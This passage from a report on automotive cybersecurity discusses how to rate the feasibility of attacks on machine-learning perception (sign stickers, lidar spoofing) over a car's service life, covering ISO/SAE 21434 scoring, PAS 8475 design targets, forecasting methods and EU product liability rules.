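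A closed group can warn manufacturers before criminals learn of an attack, and it can agree on how many points the attack should score. The lidar researchers instead released their parts list to everybody at once, so manufacturers learned of it no earlier than attackers did. However, anyone can check a published attack. Hamon and Junklewitz found out how fragile one sticker method was only because its code was public.

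The closest equivalent to laboratory testing in vehicle approval is paragraph 5.1.2 of UN R155, which requires the approval authority or its technical service to test a vehicle of each type. They test by sampling, with a focus on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. If engineers have rated the sticker attack's feasibility as very low, its risk value is only 2, and the testers may well test other attacks instead. A smartcard laboratory starts with its own search for attacks, so an outdated score in the manufacturer's file has less influence on what it tries.

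## Should a rating allow for attacks that do not yet exist?

A rating based on current attacks is usually enough if the manufacturer notices new attacks quickly and can fix the component within months. If nobody can fix the component after sale, the manufacturer has to allow for better attacks while designing the car. It can do this without changing the rating, by writing the extra resistance into the design requirements.

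People in the field have rarely debated this question directly. The three main answers come mostly from the methods that standards writers and researchers use, and only partly from their published arguments.

### Keeping the rating current

Under ISO/SAE 21434's attack-potential method, engineers score the time and expertise an attack requires based on what experts know at the time, so by default the rating reflects current feasibility. A laboratory can check such a rating, but nobody can test a claim about how long an attack will take in 2035.

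Forecasts can also overestimate or underestimate how easy an attack will become. After the lidar attacks of 2019 and 2020, newer lidars made fake cars harder to inject, although an engineer might have expected this to become steadily easier. Meanwhile, hiding real objects became easier.

A more practical objection is that forward-looking ratings would push most threats to high, so that manufacturers could no longer use them to set priorities. Breier and Hou scored four attacks on chips in a way that makes this effect visible:

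| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower working unnoticed on a stranger's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the voltage during a security check | 14, medium | 8, high | 18, medium |
| Working out a key from power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 18, medium |
| Electromagnetic pulse during a software check | 27, very low | 11, high | 21, low |

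For a first attacker, the four attacks fall into three bands. Once every method is public and the attacker has unlimited access, all four rate high (middle column). The ratings differ again if the attacker has to reach someone else's car unnoticed, so allowing for future attacks doesn't always make the ratings useless. But attacks on perception are closer to the unlimited-access case, because anyone can reach a road sign or stand beside a road with a laser. The objection is therefore serious for machine learning components.

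*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which applies a vehicle risk method to energy storage systems, takes the extreme approach of leaving feasibility unrated. It assesses all 37 threats on impact alone because a general method can't assume operational data from a particular site. This is the cautious choice, but it means feasibility can't help decide which threats to address first. The paper lists the omission as a limitation.

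A high rating from the start can also make monitoring less useful. If engineers rate the feasibility of the sticker attack as high at release because they expect better stickers, a later paper can't raise the rating, and they may not notice when the attack actually becomes that feasible.

### Rating for the whole service life

One argument for a forward-looking rating is that a manufacturer chooses the sensor, the control unit and its computing power before the first car leaves the factory, and can change little of this afterwards. A rating that covers only the attacks feasible on the day of approval gives designers no reason to prepare for the following 15 years. UN R155 already requires some foresight, since manufacturers have to consider encryption algorithms that will soon be deprecated.

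Breier and Hou come closest to defending this position. Because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, they want engineers to rate an attack on a chip as if the attacker had a published procedure to follow, unless the preparatory research has to be repeated for each unit. Engineers would use the same scores even if nobody had published an attack, until they had evidence that the chip resists.

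In one example, an attacker tries to recover keys from a security chip by measuring its power consumption. The attack scores 27 points, with a risk value of 2, if the supplier provides a suitable evaluation summary, and 8 points, with a risk value of 5, if it doesn't. The manufacturer gets credit for the chip's resistance only after somebody has examined it, and a description of the countermeasures is not enough.

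These rules cover attacks on chips but not sensor spoofing. Rating for a follower also suits sticker and lidar attacks, which likewise become easier once someone publishes a method. The evidence rule is less suited to them, because a test can show that today's stickers fail on a model but gives little assurance about a technique someone invents in 2035.

Breier and Hou also offer a way to set priorities when many attacks rate high. They base the amount of evidence required on an attack's impact and reach. They ask for test results if a severe attack exposes a key that all cars of a type share, but a supplier's evaluation summary may be enough if the attack affects only the attacked car. A manufacturer could rank perception threats similarly, dealing with a sticker that fools every car running the same model before an attack that someone has to adapt to each car.

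### A separate design target

A manufacturer can also record separately what attackers can do now and what the design should withstand. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 will include an entry for the second, called the targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which is the rating a component should reach with its controls in place. In *Overview of PAS 8475*, Lightman, who co-chairs the group drafting the document, shows how a customer might use the TAF.

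In Lightman's example, a customer is developing a system in which a secure gateway protects a supplier's component. The customer gives the supplier a target of TAF 1 for the component's communication path, which means the controls must reduce the attack's feasibility to medium. The supplier can choose the controls, and the customer doesn't have to reveal the design of the whole system.

The document also covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL), which determine how thoroughly engineers carry out security work. According to Lightman, these levels should depend on stable factors instead of risk, because risk can change over time. Wooderson names these factors as impact and attack vector. The drafters therefore recognised that risk changes, but they kept it out of the assurance level instead of forecasting it.

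Neither presentation mentions future attacks. The definition of TAF compares a component before and after engineers add controls, but it doesn't specify whether the controls must withstand an attacker from 2026 or one from 2040. A manufacturer that wants a margin for future attacks has to add it, for example by requiring a rating of "low or very low until the end of 2041, against an attacker with published code".

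The drafters had hoped to publish the document in early 2026, but in October Breier and Hou still described it as under publication. Wooderson says it will be valid for three years, with one possible extension of three more, while Lightman says two years, renewable up to four. In either case, cars designed with it will probably still be in use when it expires.

In Wooderson's diagram, targets belong to requirements, which engineers derive from cybersecurity goals. If a manufacturer accepts a threat because its current feasibility is very low, it may set no goal for that threat and therefore no target. This would leave out the threats whose ratings could rise most. The manufacturer can avoid this by setting a target for every threat with a severe impact, whatever its current feasibility rating.

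The second difficulty is proving that the component meets its target. Independent laboratories could help, but *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) notes that critics consider evaluation slow, expensive and hard to extend to the variety of car components. Laboratories also cannot test a model against an attack that nobody has invented. A target for a machine learning component is therefore more useful if it leads to features that engineers can inspect, such as a second sensor, spare computing power or a way to switch the function off.

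### Estimating a future rating

Both a forward-looking rating and a dated design target need an estimate of future effort. Engineers can produce one in several ways.

They can write scenarios for each factor. The table adds invented scores for a ready-made device to the earlier example of an attack that hides objects from a fingerprinting lidar.

| Factor | Today | Somebody publishes a method | Somebody sells a ready-made device |
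|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 34, very low | 18, medium | 9, high |

The factors often change together, which affects how likely a scenario is. If the required time, expertise and equipment each had an independent 30% chance of falling, the chance that all three fell would be 2.7%. But a single device could reduce all three, and the chance would then be close to 30%.

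**Expert elicitation** means asking several specialists for their own estimates before they discuss them. Analysts disagree even about present-day feasibility scores, which is a good reason not to rely on one person's forecast. The question has to be precise, such as how likely it is that a proficient person will be able to carry out the attack within a month by the end of 2035. If five experts answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, the median is 30%, and the wide range shows how uncertain the forecast is. The company can later score each forecast by squaring the difference between the estimate and the outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecast of 30% gets 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

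**Trend extrapolation** needs a series of comparable measurements. New attacks lowered the accuracy of MIT's hardened digit-reading model by 1.62 points in less than four years, and at that rate would lower it by another six or seven points in 15 years. But accuracy doesn't measure the effort an attack takes, and progress can be abrupt, as it was when researchers bypassed lidar fingerprinting. Extrapolation is safer for gradual changes, such as those in equipment prices.

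Engineers can also **score the attack as if working code were already public**, which is close to what Breier and Hou propose for chips. This means setting the required knowledge to public and rating time, expertise and equipment for somebody who follows instructions. The method is quick and doesn't require guessing when an attack will be published. However, it treats an attack that someone will publish next month the same as one nobody will ever publish, and it can't cover a kind of attack the engineers haven't thought of.

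### Trend Micro's forecast from 2021

In September 2021 the security company Trend Micro published *Identifying Cybersecurity Focus Areas in Connected Cars*, by Huq, Vosseler and Baba. The paper rates the 69 attack vectors in Annex 5 of UN R155 under 2021 conditions and forecasts their ratings for five to ten years later.

They used DREAD, a general model for rating software threats. It gives 1 to 3 points each for how much damage the attack does, how reliably an attacker can repeat it, how easy it is to launch, how many users it affects, and how easy the weakness is to find. A total of 12 to 15 is high, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low. More points mean more risk, the reverse of the attack-potential scale, and the total combines the effort an attack takes with the harm it does.

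Huq and colleagues based their second set of ratings on nine predictions. These included cars routinely exchanging messages and running many third-party apps, with software that gives those apps access to the car's systems. They also expected expert techniques to become devices that anyone can buy, as had already happened with attacks on wireless car keys. Trend Micro's *The Evolution of Connected Cars* gives this as one reason why no threat kept a low rating.

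| Risk rating | 2021 | Five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| High | 22% | 43% |
| Medium | 53% | 57% |
| Low | 25% | 0% |

The method favoured an increase in high ratings because Huq and colleagues didn't re-rate threats that were already high, which they didn't expect to fall. Fifteen threats became high, and 13 score exactly 12, so losing one point would make any of them medium. Another was rated high although its points add up to only 11, which is medium on the researchers' own scale. The near doubling of high ratings therefore depends on many small judgements.

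The forecast gives partial support to the objection about priorities. The low category disappeared, but more than half of the threats still weren't high.

It is too early to judge the whole forecast because it covers 2026 to 2031. Nobody appears to have published a systematic check, and one would be difficult because the forecast gives no probabilities or separate dates for individual threats.

Huq and colleagues' scores for extracting a car's software already look too optimistic. They considered extraction extremely difficult and gave it the lowest scores for repeatability and ease of launch in both periods. But Breier and Hou list a 2023 study in which researchers extracted software and secrets from two manufacturers' gateway units without modifying the hardware. In 2025 another group used inexpensive equipment to take over all three computing subsystems of a connected electric car. These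 successes are hard to reconcile with the lowest possible scores, although they don't show that extraction is easy on most cars.

The forecast is of little help for perception. Huq and colleagues skipped sensor interference because its rating was already high, and left out falsified sensor readings because the entry was too vague. They discussed attacks that use stickers on road signs separately and called them "very low-tech and easily executable", but did not rate them. Two years later, Hamon and Junklewitz needed considerable effort to reproduce one.

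### Warning time and repair time

How much a manufacturer needs a forecast depends on how much warning it gets and how quickly it can act. The comparison below is inferred from the evidence on attacks and repairs, not taken from a standard. Both cases are invented.

Let w be the time between the first public sign of a better attack and the day the attack becomes easy enough to move its rating into a higher band. Let n be the time the manufacturer needs to notice that first sign, and f the time it then needs to fix the fleet. The cars are exposed for

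n + f − w

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Mosca's inequality compares similar quantities for encryption, but here the clock starts with the first sign of the attack.

In past cases, w has varied widely. Researchers presented an early way around lidar fingerprinting about a year before the full version, so an attentive manufacturer might have had up to 12 months' warning. For many image defences, w was zero because the first sign of an attack was a paper that already broke them.

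The first case is a sign reader that can receive updates over the air. A paper describes a sticker that is better at fooling it, and eight months later somebody releases working code that raises feasibility from low to high. The manufacturer notices the paper after two months and needs seven more to retrain the model, test it and install it in every car. The cars are therefore exposed for one month (2 + 7 − 8). If the manufacturer needs only two weeks after noticing the paper to stop the speed control from acting on signs, the cars aren't exposed at all.

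If the working code appears with the first paper, w is zero, and the cars are exposed for nine months without the temporary restriction or two and a half months with it. The manufacturer then gains more from faster monitoring and a remote off switch than from a better forecast.

The second case is a lidar unit whose detection software nobody can change. A car goes on sale at the start of 2027 and stays in use until the end of 2041. The attack that hides objects has very low feasibility at first. At the end of 2030, somebody starts selling a ready-made device for it, and feasibility becomes high. The car is exposed for the remaining 11 years, even if the manufacturer notices the device on the first day. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 and stays there.

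The manufacturer could end this exposure earlier only by fitting new hardware. Suppose that this would cost €900 per car, while adding a second sensor during design, which would catch the attack, costs €45. If p is the chance that the attack becomes easy during the car's life, the second sensor is cheaper on average when

900 × p > 45

which means when p is more than 5%. The calculation leaves out injuries, which would lower the threshold, and cars that owners scrap before the refit, which would raise it. It also shows that a rough forecast can be good enough. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 60% should still make the same design decision.

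| Approach | Sign reader that can be fixed in months | Lidar unit that can't be updated |
|---|---|---|
| Current rating with monitoring | Works if the manufacturer notices quickly or can restrict the function | The manufacturer learns of the problem too late to prevent it |
| Forward-looking rating | May be high from the start and hide later changes | Draws designers' attention to the problem in time |
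| Current rating with a design target | The target can require a remote off switch | The target can require a second sensor, and the rating still shows when the attack has become easy |

For the lidar unit, the design target works only if engineers base it on a forward-looking estimate. If they used only the current rating, they would see a risk value of 2 and might do nothing.

Many components start out like the sign reader and end up like the lidar unit. If a manufacturer supplies updates for 10 years and the car lasts 15, nobody can fix the model during the last five years. The off switch therefore has to work without the manufacturer's servers, or the manufacturer has to restrict the function before support ends.

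### What the law treats as foreseeable

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. Software now counts as a product, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules in Germany will also cover AI systems.

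"Foreseeable" has a narrow meaning in the directive. A court deciding whether a car is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", according to the directive's recitals. Driving past a road sign is a foreseeable use of a car. Putting a sticker on the sign is neither lawful nor a use of the car, so the court doesn't directly ask whether the manufacturer foresaw it.

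To decide whether a car is defective, the court asks whether it was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective, and the attacker's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A more robust model in next year's car doesn't by itself make this year's car defective. National negligence laws also remain in force, and under them a court may well ask what a careful manufacturer would have foreseen.

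The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. It covers the time of sale and the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which includes any time when it can supply software updates. A paper published years after a connected car is sold could therefore weaken this defence.

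Courts have not yet decided how this defence applies to a new attack on an old kind of weakness. If somebody invents a much easier sticker attack in 2035, the manufacturer could argue that nobody knew the technique when it sold the car. The victim could reply that researchers have been fooling sign-reading models with stickers since 2018. The victim's argument looks stronger, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the easier attack already existed.

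A manufacturer's risk assessment may become evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. A forward-looking rating could then show that engineers expected the attack to become easier. Leaving the rating out, as a cautious lawyer might prefer, wouldn't restore the defence, because the test doesn't depend on what the company actually knew.

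A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect is the lack of an update that was necessary for safety and that it could have supplied. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable on this ground if the owner fails to install one. In the sign reader case, the company could legally decide not to retrain the model, but it might then have to compensate people injured because of the sticker.

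These rules fit the lidar unit less well. Since nobody can update it, the manufacturer could argue that its control over the unit ended with the sale, and that neither later research nor missing updates should count against it. This would reward companies for building parts that they can't fix. A court could avoid that result by considering the car's expected lifespan. It could find that a car meant to last 15 years was defective from the start if its safety depended on software that nobody could change.

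Manufacturers can't rely on the state-of-knowledge defence everywhere in the EU. Member states may keep existing rules that exclude it, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, unless the victim has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. For the lidar car sold at the start of 2027, the right would normally expire at the start of 2037. The car is exposed to the attack from 2031 to 2041, so people injured from 2037 onward would have to rely on other laws.
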